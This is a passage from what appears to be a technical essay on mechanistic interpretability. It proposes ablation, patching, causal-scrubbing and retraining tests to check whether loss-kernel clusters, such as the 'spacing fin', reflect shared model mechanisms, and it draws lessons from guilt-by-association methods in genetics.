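Nobody has published tests that separate these four explanations. The design below is a proposal, and there are no results for it yet.

Adding new tokens can change the UMAP layout, so it would be better to measure tokens using the 16 susceptibilities directly. We can average the susceptibilities for spaces that follow about 40 spaces, then subtract the averages for spaces that follow just one. This gives a direction from the base of the fin to its outer part. A token's fin score is its position along that direction, scaled so that 0 is typical after one space and 1 is typical after about 40. We should compute the direction on some of the texts and test only on the others.

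| Explanations compared | Inputs | Predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and copying | Text in which every line starts with exactly 12 spaces | Counting: the probability of another space drops sharply after the 12th. Copying: it stays near 92% |
| Counting and position | A space that follows 5 others, placed 100 or 900 tokens into the text | Counting: same fin score. Position: higher score at 900 |
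| Counting and same next token | Two spaces with equal loss, one after 5 spaces and one after 40 | Counting: higher score after 40. Same next token: no difference |
| Copying and position | An equals sign that follows 1 or 40 others, always 500 tokens into the text | Copying: higher score after 40. Position: no difference |
| Copying and same next token | Two spaces with equal loss, one after a run of spaces and one after a word | Copying: higher score after the run. Same next token: no difference |
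| Position and same next token | Two spaces with equal loss, each after a word, 100 and 900 tokens into the text | Position: higher score at 900. Same next token: no difference |

The 92% comes from counting. In a run of 12 spaces, another space follows each of the first 11, and a word follows the last. A head that copies whatever followed earlier spaces would therefore predict a space with probability 11/12, or about 92%, at every point in the run. To do better, the model must distinguish the 12th space from the others.

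This test also takes the least work, because it needs only the unmodified model's predictions. If the model fails, that rules out exact counting of indentation. The model might still count roughly, or use the count for something else, so the counting hypothesis should specify what the count is for.

The comparison between counting and position could start with existing data. The 260,000 tokens include about 42,000 spacing tokens, and many of the short runs probably come late in a text. Long runs are rare, so most of the inputs with 40 spaces would have to be artificial. The model may behave oddly on artificial text because its training data contained nothing similar.

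More than one explanation may be partly right, so a researcher could vary the run length, the position and the repeated token independently and estimate the effect of each. The heads might also respond to something that isn't in the table, such as the proportion of recent tokens that are spaces, whether or not those spaces are next to each other. Scattering 40 spaces among 40 words would test that.

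### A full version of the counting hypothesis

Even if counting did best on all these inputs, we would have only an association between the number of spaces and the susceptibilities. To make a claim about mechanism, we would have to choose components. That is harder because, as Wang and colleagues note, no small set of heads obviously encodes the fin.

One place to start is the heads that attend to the previous token. The first layer has two, 0:1 and 0:4. Baker and colleagues found that 0:1 has an average susceptibility of −1.89 for spaces in computer code, compared with −1.49 for the neighbouring head 0:0. This is a weak clue, since susceptibilities barely correlate with the effects of ablation.

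These two heads could help the model measure the length of a run of spaces. The first space in a run is the only one whose previous token isn't a space, so the heads can mark it. If a head in the second layer then attends equally to every space in the run, the mark makes up a quarter of that head's output after 4 spaces and a twentieth after 20. The model could then compute the length of the run from the strength of the mark.

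The hypothesis covers runs of 1 to 40 spaces. To test it, we replace the output of 0:1 and 0:4 at the first space with their output at a space in the middle of a run, which should erase the mark. The model should then treat a short run as a long one. After 4 spaces, the probability of another space should move at least half of the way towards its normal value after 20 spaces. A shift of less than a tenth of the way would refute the hypothesis, and so would an equally large shift when we make the same replacement at the third space, which has no mark to erase. Anything in between would be inconclusive. (The test only works if the model's normal predictions after 4 and 20 spaces are clearly different, so we should check that first.)

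This mechanism may well be wrong, but one experiment could show that. It is hard to think of one that would refute the bare claim that the model has a structure for counting.

### How guilt by association fared in genetics

Wang and colleagues justify their approach by comparing it to a method in genetics called "guilt by association". Geneticists measure how active thousands of genes are under different conditions and link genes whose activity rises and falls together. If a gene of unknown function is linked mainly to genes that repair DNA, they infer that it probably repairs DNA too. Wang and colleagues apply the same logic to groups of components that respond together, and describe it as a principled way to discover what those components do.

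Early reports on guilt by association in genetics were favourable. Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005), in *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*, found that it applied generally across a large and varied collection of gene-activity data. Many methods also did well on the usual test, which is to hide the known functions of some genes and check whether those functions can be recovered from the genes' links.

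Later work found that guilt-by-association methods often predicted gene function well for the wrong reason. Some genes have many known functions and also many links. An algorithm can score well by assigning every function to these genes, without using information about which genes are linked to which. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, showed that this is a main source of the methods' success and estimated that the number of links per gene explains about half of it. Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, describe such predictions as mostly correct but generic.

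In *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) found that 23 links between 45 genes could score as well at predicting gene function as a mouse network with 4.5 million links. They chose those links because the linked genes shared many known functions, so this wasn't a fair test of prediction. But it showed that a good score needn't reflect information spread throughout a network.

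They also removed links one at a time from a yeast network of 72,481 links and, for each function, found the link whose removal most reduced the network's success in predicting it. On average, that link accounted for 39% of the success. A new prediction would usually involve other genes and links, so the good score would provide little reason to trust it. The main exception was groups of proteins that physically bind together, because their genes are densely linked to one another and no single link matters much.

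Gillis and Pavlidis think that guilt by association works when a biologist examines one gene at a time and can test a suspicious link under controlled conditions, but that it fails when researchers apply it automatically to whole networks. *State of the interactomes*, an evaluation of many gene networks, adopts one of their recommended checks by comparing every network's predictions with a baseline that uses only the number of links per gene.

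Both problems could affect a loss kernel. Some photographs may appear in a great many neighbour lists, like the genes with many links. We could check for this on ImageNet by replacing every photograph's 30 neighbours with the 30 photographs that appear most often in other lists, then recomputing the agreement with WordNet. If agreement barely fell, the particular correlations would be contributing little to it. The agreement might also come mostly from one large group, such as dogs, which we could test by removing all the dogs.

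Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of the catalogues of known gene functions that geneticists use to score their predictions. But they can intervene on any component of a small model within minutes, while a geneticist may need months in a laboratory. This speed favours the case-by-case approach that Gillis and Pavlidis recommend, which requires researchers to choose which clusters are worth testing.

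### Which clusters to pursue

A cluster should first be stable. In genetics, the links that mattered most in yeast were no more likely than others to matter in humans (the correlation was −0.02). The spacing fin is more consistent, appearing in all four models. But Wang and colleagues disturbed the weights with only one group of settings (γ = 300 and nβ = 30), so we don't know whether the fin would appear with others. All four models also learned from the same kind of text and used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This tokenizer often makes a space its own token, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the fin more prominent. Looking for the fin in a model with a different tokenizer would be a stricter test.

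Surprise is also useful, because an expected cluster is unlikely to lead to a new mechanism. However, surprising patterns are not especially likely to be causal. One of the systems in *Searching for What Matters* looks for results that would most change its expectations, and only 21% of its hypotheses passed the test. The paper suggests that the system may have pursued unexpected correlations and neglected real but unsurprising causes. It therefore seems sensible to use surprise only to choose among clusters that are already stable.

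A cluster's size on a UMAP plot is a poor guide to its importance. The fin is one of the map's most visible features, but it disappears when Wang and colleagues plot the three directions with the most variance. These account for 98.4% of the total variance, so the fin seems to depend on the remaining 1.6%. A better measure is how much the supposed mechanism could improve the model's predictions. For the fin, we could compare the model's loss on long runs of spaces with that of a simple rule that copies whatever followed earlier spaces. If the two are about equal, there is little left for a counting mechanism to explain.

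Finally, the pairs in a cluster need matched controls. Inputs can cluster together because they have the same label, the same next token or a similar loss, none of which requires an interesting mechanism. Adam and colleagues accounted for labels by deleting links between photographs with the same label, but matched controls can account for all three factors.

For the coat and the animal, a suitable control is another pair of photographs with the same two labels and about the same losses, in which the coat has a short, flat pile and the animal has just been clipped. If R is as high for this pair as for the original, long fur isn't the reason for the correlation, and searching the network for a component that detects long fur is pointless. If R is clearly lower over a few dozen such pairs, an ablation would be worth the effort.

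## Tests that intervene on the model's components

If the photographs of the fur coat and the animal are still more strongly correlated than those matched controls, it makes sense to change parts of Inception-v1. A single ablation that damages the model's answers on both photographs is weak evidence that they share a specific mechanism, because some components matter to almost every input.

### A test for a shared mechanism

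Researchers already use each of the checks below, though not on pairs from a loss kernel. Together they make a reasonable test of whether two correlated inputs share a mechanism:

1. Take other photographs of fur coats, ablate one component at a time, and record how much the loss rises. Call the few components with the largest effects S. Leaving out the original coat keeps its quirks from deciding what goes into S.
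2. Ablate S and measure how much the loss rises on the original coat and on the animal.
3. Measure the rise on control photographs, which should be uncorrelated with the coat but otherwise like the animal. Other animals with about the same initial loss would do.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random groups of components, each as large as S and from the same layers.
5. Patch the activations of S from the animal into the coat, then from a smooth leather jacket into the coat.
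6. Swap the roles of the coat and the animal, and repeat everything on a few dozen other pairs.

We can combine the ablation results into one number. Write Δ(x, S) for the rise in loss on photograph x when we ablate S, and Q for a random group. Then

shared harm = [Δ(animal, S) − Δ(control, S)] − [Δ(animal, Q) − Δ(control, Q)]

Suppose ablating S raises the loss by 0.7 on the animal and 0.1 on the controls, while ablating random groups raises it by 0.15 on the animal and 0.1 on the controls. The shared harm is (0.7 − 0.1) − (0.15 − 0.1) = 0.55. Subtracting the increase on the controls removes any damage that S does to every photograph, and subtracting the difference for random groups adjusts the result in case this animal is easy to get wrong.

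Patching then tests whether S does the same thing for both photographs. If S registers how much fur there is, its activations on the animal should serve the coat about as well as its own do, while those from the leather jacket should raise the coat's loss. Both results are necessary, because if neither patch has any effect, S may not matter to the coat at all. (Activations in an image network also have positions, so the fur should be in roughly the same part of both pictures.)

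| Ablating S harms | Patching S into the coat | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coat and animal, but not the controls | The animal's activations do little harm and the jacket's do a lot | They share a component and, at this level of detail, a computation |
| Coat and animal, but not the controls | Both do about the same harm | They share a component, but there is no evidence of a shared computation |
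| Coat, animal and controls | Either result | S is general-purpose, so this is no evidence of a special link |
| Coat only | Either result | They don't share a mechanism that runs through S |

A failure in the last row refutes only the claim that the two photographs share something through S. They might still share something that the search for S missed. Researchers who don't name the hypothesis's components in advance should at least state how they will choose them.

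*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, sets a similar standard for claims about a single circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it. The effect should also hold on new examples.

### What the controls catch

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran the ablation part of this test on whole tasks. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they estimated which parts of the model mattered most and treated those as the task's circuit. They then compared how much accuracy each task lost when they ablated its own circuit with how much it lost when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits.

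For circuits of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method for finding circuits. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Yet on most tasks, ablating a circuit of whole components did more harm than ablating a random group of the same size. So the random groups in step 4 would not have exposed the problem, but the control inputs in step 3 would have.

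In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker. Shared dependence on such components is weak evidence that two inputs have anything more specific in common.

Testing neurons has a different drawback. In the typical case, about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one prompt belonged to the circuit for its task, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. If we choose neurons using other fur coats, we could therefore miss most of the neurons that matter for this one. I would test both neurons and whole components and report both results.

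The method used to choose S also matters. Li and Subramani used two fast approximations to estimate the effect of patching each component. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If a network is small enough to ablate every component directly, doing so would be better than approximating.

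Li and Subramani use these results to question the inference that Merullo and colleagues drew from the 78% overlap between GPT-2 Medium's name and colour circuits. I think the objection has less force there than in general, because Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, leaving out the feed-forward blocks that make up much of the overlap elsewhere. They also tested the roles of some heads, using random heads as a control. When they stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy on the colour task fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what picking one of the three colours at random would give. When they did the same to three random heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

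Random groups are also useful for testing clusters of components. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped attention heads that focus sharply on the same inputs, then compared the effect of ablating a group with the effect of ablating five random groups of heads. In two ordinary language models with about a billion weights each, ablating the clustered heads did more damage than ablating random ones. The third model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward subnetworks. Its clustering signal was about three standard deviations above what random splits of the data produced, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions.

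Xu's positive results vary in strength. In one, the model got only 1% of the answers right before any ablation. Ablating the chosen group raised the loss by 1.85, while ablating random groups raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69. With only five random groups, the chosen group has a one in six chance of doing the most damage by luck. Using 99 random groups would reduce that chance to one in a hundred.

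### Checking what a component computes

Ordinary patching asks whether the output changes. An interchange intervention is stricter because the hypothesis must say what the output will change to.

An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. We suspect it adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular part. On the input 1, 3, 5, the stored sum would be 4 and the answer is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the stored sum would be 9 and the answer is 15. If we copy that part's activations from the second run into the first, the network should add 9 and 5 and answer 14.

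Neither input has 14 as its answer, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still score low on it, which would mean that it adds in some other way.

To test the fur hypothesis, we could run the network on the full fur coat but replace the activations of S with those from a coat that has fur only on its collar. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should move part of the way towards the value it takes when we use the leather jacket's activations. We would not expect this intermediate result if S merely helped the network recognise coats.

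Causal scrubbing tests the other half of a hypothesis, which is its claims about what doesn't matter. If S matters only through the amount of fur, we can replace its activations with those from any other photograph with as much fur. If the hypothesis says that certain other components are irrelevant, we can replace theirs with activations from photographs chosen at random. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements together, over many inputs, and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

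loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (original loss − shuffled loss)

We get the shuffled loss by randomly reassigning the correct labels among the photographs. If the original loss is 1.0, the shuffled loss is 7.0, and the scrubbed loss is 2.2, the hypothesis recovers (2.2 − 7.0)/(1.0 − 7.0) = 80%.

A high score doesn't prove the hypothesis. A hypothesis that treats the entire network as one component that "computes the label" permits hardly any replacements, so it will score 100% without explaining anything. Errors can also cancel out, as when a false hypothesis permits replacements that raise the loss by 0.5 on half the photographs and lower it by 0.5 on the rest, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing the outputs photograph by photograph would reveal this. One can also look for the permitted replacements that worsen performance the most, since a true hypothesis should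 pass the test even with those.

### From clusters to circuits

Researchers have already started from clusters of inputs to study circuits, using gradients instead of a loss kernel. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They computed the gradient of the loss on each token and used the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients to sort the tokens into 400 clusters. These similarities are close to what a loss kernel would give at high γ.

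Michaud and colleagues reasoned that if the model uses the same internal module to predict two tokens, the gradients for that module's weights should be similar, so they grouped predictions with similar gradients into clusters. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a coherent reason. Others were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence, where the predicted numbers differ. But the researchers call the method crude and say the clusters don't provide a mechanistic understanding. The method also assumes that each prediction relies on only one skill, which they consider unlikely.

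*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treated clusters of this kind as the behaviours to explain and built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features. For each cluster, it identified the features that affect the model's predictions. This produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had chosen by hand.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) revisits a circuit found in this way, for the succession cluster (number 382) in Pythia-70M. The original circuit contains the features that affect the model's prediction. The paper's new circuit contains the earlier features that activate one feature in the third attention layer, so it describes an intermediate step.

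This work shows that one can automate the step from clusters to circuits. It is weaker evidence that the clusters correspond to mechanisms, because the search would return influential features for any set of tokens, even a random one. To test the clusters, we would have to ablate a cluster's circuit and compare how much performance drops on its tokens and on similar tokens outside it. Features may suit this test. In preliminary tests on one model, Li and Subramani found that feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits, though only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

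As of early December 2026, no published work seems to test loss-kernel or susceptibility clusters by patching or ablation. In Pythia-14M, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for italics form separate clusters. Gordon and colleagues describe these clusters as "indicating distinct computational mechanisms", but their evidence is the separation itself.

A researcher could easily test the claim by finding the neurons or features that matter for multiplication asterisks, ablating them, and checking whether the model still predicts italics asterisks. If the mechanisms are distinct, the ablation should harm those predictions no more than it harms predictions of unrelated tokens. The arithmetic network of Adam and colleagues would be an even simpler place to start because it has two layers. Ablating the parts that matter most for addition would show whether division still works without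 them.

### Nested brackets in Pythia-1B

The closest thing to such a test concerns components rather than inputs. Ji and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the components of Pythia-1B, one based on small disturbances to the weights and the other on ablation. The model's task was to predict the closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )", a problem with a known solution. The standard algorithm keeps a list of open brackets, called a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top, removes the top one whenever a bracket closes, and predicts the closing bracket that matches the one on top.

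They first identified a circuit without using the weight disturbances. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, then restored components to the ablated model until it regained 80% of its preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. They used further tests to assign 26 components to five stages, from reading the current bracket to producing the answer.

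To check that the components of the second stage really carry the stack, they fitted a 24-dimensional subspace of the activations to the stack's contents. (A subspace is a set of directions, so one can remove part of a component's output and leave the rest.) They fitted it on one set of strings and tested it on 384 others:

| What they removed | Accuracy on closing brackets |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61.4% |
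| The stack subspace | 14.8% |
| Random subspaces of the same size | 58.4% to 62.6% |

Removing 24 arbitrary directions does almost nothing, so the effect of removing the stack subspace is good evidence that the model uses the directions in it. The effect extends from artificial strings to natural text, where removing the stack subspace lowered accuracy on brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%.

Ji and colleagues disturbed one component's weights at a time and measured the average change in the model's predictions. They kept the disturbances small because standard SGLD draws had strayed too far. They ranked the 144 components by this measure and by the effect of ablation. On artificial strings, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was only 0.16 on natural text, but this was measured on 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 for the artificial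 strings.

Both figures depend on the scaling of the disturbances. In the main comparison, Ji and colleagues moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights around it. When they moved all weights by the same absolute amount instead, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. This second method made the disturbances smaller, and their smaller size may explain part of the increase. The Gaussian factor in the loss kernel's probe distribution also treats all weights equally, so rescaling the weights might change a kernel too.

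They also trained probes, which are simple linear models that predict a quantity from the activations. In the second layer, a probe for the nesting depth (how many brackets are open) explained 86% of the variance before the model had any training. A probe for the distance back to the last unclosed bracket explained only 3% before the model was trained and 68% afterwards. Since a probe can recover a quantity from an untrained network, recovering it doesn't show that the network uses it.

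This comparison never pairs inputs, so it can't show whether a high R between two inputs predicts a shared mechanism. The same setup could test that. Ablating each of the 144 components in turn gives every input a list of 144 changes in loss. For 1,000 inputs, this takes 144,000 runs of the model and allows 499,500 pairs of lists to be compared. If pairs with a high R also had similar lists, after allowing for components that matter for every input, that would be much more relevant evidence for the loss kernel than its agreement with WordNet.

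### When an intervention misleads

#### Backup components

If two components do the same job, ablating either one may have no effect because the other still does it. For example, partway through Pythia-1B's training, ablating its eight first-layer heads one at a time lowered the model's score for preferring the right bracket by a total of 0.08. Ablating all eight together lowered it by 2.80, out of about 3.55, so a search that ablated only single components would have missed them.

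The usual response is to ablate groups of components, but 144 components make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples, so researchers need some way to choose which groups to test. Ji and colleagues tried to predict which pairs interact from disturbances to the weights, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.16 with the results of joint ablation, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

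Measuring more than the loss also helps. In one of Xu's tests, ablating the heads sharply reduced the model's score for the correct token but raised the loss hardly more than ablating random groups of heads did. Xu attributes this to later parts of the network partly compensating for the missing heads.

#### Activations that never occur

Replacing a component's output with zero can put the network in a state that no real input produces, and the drop in score may come from that state. Zeroing the first-layer heads in the finished model lowered the score by 1.78 out of 3.56. Replacing each head's output with its average for that position in the text lowered it by only 0.14. So on these strings, most of the heads' apparent importance came from an output that barely depends on the particular brackets.

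An average activation may not correspond to any real input either. Activations from another real input are safer, which is one reason causal scrubbing uses them. Even then, combining activations from two inputs can create a state that neither input would produce alone.

#### Patching illusions

Patching a single direction can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a component's output has two parts, u and v. The value of u depends on how much fur is in the photograph, but u doesn't affect any later layer. Later layers do depend on v, but v is the same for every photograph. The component therefore passes no information about fur to the rest of the network.

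Let (u, v) be (0, 0) for the leather jacket and (2, 0) for the fur coat. Patching the whole output from the coat into the jacket changes only u, so the model's answer stays the same. Now suppose we patch only the diagonal direction, halfway between the u and v axes. The coat and the jacket differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patch therefore changes v from 0 to 1 and the answer shifts, so we might conclude that we had found the fur direction.

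Removing a direction can mislead in the same way. Removing the diagonal from the coat's output turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which changes v again. Random directions are a weak safeguard when the researcher has searched for the direction with the largest effect, because the search may favour this kind of combination.

In this example, patching the whole component has no effect, which exposes the illusion. Another check keeps only the proposed directions and discards the rest. This would also expose the illusion, because keeping only the diagonal would turn (2, 0) into (1, 1) and disturb the answer. Ji and colleagues ran a version of this check on brackets. In 24 components, they kept only four subspaces, for the current token, the stack, the position and the answer. The model retained 76% of its preference for the correct bracket, which makes it less likely that the subspaces as a whole are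 an illusion.

#### Several explanations that pass

The Stanford AI Lab post concedes that researchers could match the steps of an algorithm to parts of a large network in an astronomical number of ways. Researchers use probes and similar tools to choose which matches to test, so a successful match may be the first they found of many that would work. A network may also contain more than one circuit for the same behaviour.

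When several explanations survive the tests, researchers can look for an intervention that would distinguish between them. They can also compare how well each explanation predicts the results on new inputs. Neither method guarantees that only one explanation will remain, so it's more accurate to report which explanations the tests have ruled out than to claim to have found *the* mechanism.

#### Two variables that are always equal

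The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a case where this problem affects the formal definitions. In it, a model takes two numbers, bases its output on the first and ignores the second. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the numbers are always equal. The post shows that an explanation in which the second number causes the output can satisfy a standard definition of a correct causal account, even though it fails on the input (0, 1).

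One commenter replied that causal models always depend on assumptions about the inputs. Another said that the explanation should include the condition that the two numbers are equal. The post's author agreed that this condition would be enough for correct predictions, but not for a good explanation of the mechanism, because the explanation is wrong about the cause even on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

I think the author is right about explanation, and the commenters are right that a narrower claim can still be useful. In practice, we can break the equality by changing one number while keeping the other fixed. This takes the model outside its usual inputs, so it may behave strangely, but we accept that risk to learn which number matters.

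The same difficulty would arise with the coat if every furry photograph also had blurred edges. Swapping activations between furry photographs would then work equally well whether S registers fur or blur. To distinguish the two, we would need a photograph of the smooth jacket with blurred edges and one of the fur coat with sharp edges. If S registers fur, patching in its activations from the blurred jacket should still raise the loss on the fur coat, but patching them in from the sharp fur coat should not.

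## Tests that change the training data

Ablation and patching change the trained network, but researchers can also run tests that change the training data and retrain the model. If the fur coat and the animal have a high functional correlation, meaning that their losses rise and fall together, giving the coat more weight in training should lower the loss on the animal.

### Why a covariance predicts the effect of reweighting

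Making the coat count for more shifts the probe distribution towards weight settings that do well on the coat. If those settings also tend to do well on the animal, the average loss on the animal falls.

The four draws from earlier are an example, with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the coat and 2, 2, 4 and 4 on the animal. Suppose these draws are the whole distribution, each with probability 1/4, and β = 1. The covariance is then exactly 1. Raising the coat's weight by 0.01 multiplies the probability of each draw by exp(−0.01 × its loss on the coat). After we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the average loss on the animal falls by 0.01, from 3 to 2.99, as the covariance predicts.

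The prediction gets worse for larger changes, because a covariance measures only the initial rate of change. If we double the coat's weight, the covariance predicts a fall of 1, to 2.0, but the same calculation gives 2.24.

To apply any of this to a real training run, we have to assume that gradient descent finds weight settings about as often as Bayesian sampling would. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which ordinary training approximates such sampling: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that changes slowly as the weights move. Without noise, training and sampling can give different results. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training forever without noise need not lead to the same state as training forever with noise and then letting the noise shrink to zero. A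 ball in a shallow valley stays there if nothing shakes it, but even slight shaking will eventually move it to a deeper valley next door.

The probe distribution also covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network, while retraining usually starts from new random weights and may end up outside that neighbourhood. Even sampling the neighbourhood is hard, and theoretical guarantees are difficult to obtain when many changes to the weights leave the loss the same. *From Global to Local* (2025) therefore tests samplers on deep linear networks, where one can calculate the right answer.

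Training twice on the same data can produce two different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution methods should predict how a change in the data affects the whole distribution of results over training runs. Some training examples change that distribution drastically without changing its average, so comparing two single runs could easily mislead.

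### Retraining on CIFAR-10

Kreer and colleagues tested their Bayesian influence functions by retraining ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They drew 100 random subsets of the training images and trained a new network from scratch on each, whereas removing one image at a time would have taken tens of thousands of training runs. Each image had a 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being included in a subset, depending on the experiment. They recorded every new network's loss on the 10,000 test images.

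The influence scores came from a single network trained on the full data. The sum of the scores for all training images in a subset was used to predict a test image's loss after training on that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses for each subset, averaged over the subsets.

Suppose the sums for three test images are −0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. If the new network's losses are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the two orders match and the correlation is 1. If the first two losses are swapped, the correlation is 0.5. As Kreer and colleagues write it, the formula ranks test images within a subset, so the score also reflects how the images differ regardless of the subset. Ranking the subsets separately for each test image would avoid this.

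They compared their method with three others:

- EK-FAC approximates classical influence functions. It simplifies the Hessian by treating each layer separately and splitting that layer's part into two much smaller matrices.
- TRAK compresses the gradients at random and then corrects for correlations among them.
- Gradient similarity, described earlier, makes no correction for curvature.

The Bayesian scores and EK-FAC did about equally well, and both consistently beat the other two. The Bayesian scores were slightly ahead when there were few training images and slightly behind, within the margin of error, when there were many. TRAK may have done worse than it usually would, because it normally averages over several trained networks and here it used one. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method, although Kreer and colleagues expect the Bayesian method to be faster for large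 models.

So correlations between losses contain information about the effects of retraining, at least for this network. But when Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times, the scores varied substantially between repetitions, even though the methods mostly agreed within each one. They conclude that either the linear datamodeling score is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effect of individual examples. The training was also mismatched, because the network that supplied the influence scores went through its data eight times and the retrained networks went through theirs once.

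The method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages and predicted the losses on 256 others:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 was the best result of a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling in language models. This seems plausible, since the sampled covariance should approach gradient similarity as γ rises, and they used a γ of 50,000. If the samples were good, it would be odd for the sampled covariance, which takes more compute, to score about half as high as gradient similarity.

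### Groups of examples

The linear datamodeling score assumes that the effect of a group of training examples is the sum of their individual effects. This assumption matters for clusters because the obvious experiment is to remove the whole cluster.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining. For example, a network might have one weight, w, which starts at 0, and a test loss of (w − 2)²/2. Adding either of two nearly identical examples moves w to 1, and adding both moves it to 2. The loss falls from 2 to 0.5 with one example and to 0 with both. A first-order estimate predicts a fall of 2 for each example, and so 4 for the pair, which would make the loss negative.

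Heo and colleagues add a second-order term for the curvature of the test loss. In this example, the term reduces the predicted fall for the pair by 2, which makes the prediction correct. In general, the term includes a contribution from every pair of examples, and the contribution is positive when the two examples move the model in similar directions.

They tested the correction by removing groups of similar examples and retraining the model, for six combinations of model and dataset. The plain sum ranked the groups well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but its correlation with the real effects was close to zero in the hardest cases. Adding the pairwise term improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

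They also used both versions to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 57.3 when trained on the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 on random examples and 66.9 on examples chosen with the pairwise term. The examples with the highest individual influence probably did worst because many were redundant. In a smaller test on MNIST, the plain sum had picked examples from only a few of the ten digits when the budget was small.

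Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, found that sums do much better on random groups. The sums usually put the groups in nearly the right order but got the size of the effects wrong. Rescaling each group's sum by a single factor improved R² (where 1 is a perfect fit). Splitting each group into two clusters and adjusting their contributions separately raised R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945 on photographs of dogs and fish, and from 0.965 to 0.975 on CIFAR-10. The team compared these predictions with a local mathematical model of the trained network's response, so the figures don't show how well sums predict the effects of actual retraining.

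Adding up the entries for individual examples is least reliable when the examples are similar, as they are in a loss kernel cluster. We therefore can't predict the effect of removing all the fur coats from the training data by summing the entries for each coat. The total can also be near zero when individual coats have large effects that cancel out.

### Preventing and promoting induction heads

Wang and Murfet turn the prediction around: they choose an effect and calculate which change in the data should produce it. Let χ be a table of susceptibilities with a row for each component and a column for each token. If dh lists small changes in the tokens' weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the components, then, up to a constant,

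dμ = χ dh

To get a desired dμ, they use dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This dh is the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect or, if no change does, comes as close as possible. If the desired effect lies along one of the table's main axes, dh reweights tokens according to their position on that axis.

They tried this on the 3-million-weight language model in which the spacing fin appeared. The second axis of the model's susceptibilities separates tokens that continue a repeated sequence from most others. Induction heads help predict such tokens. These heads are the part of the induction circuit that attends to whatever followed the current token last time and raises its predicted probability.

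Wang and Murfet changed how much each token counted in training according to its position on the axis. Tokens far enough toward the induction end counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, and tokens at the other end kept their normal weight, with a gradual transition in between. They trained four new models at each setting and measured how strongly the models' heads attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

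Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0, but formed sooner and became stronger with weights of 2 and 4. Models with the normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

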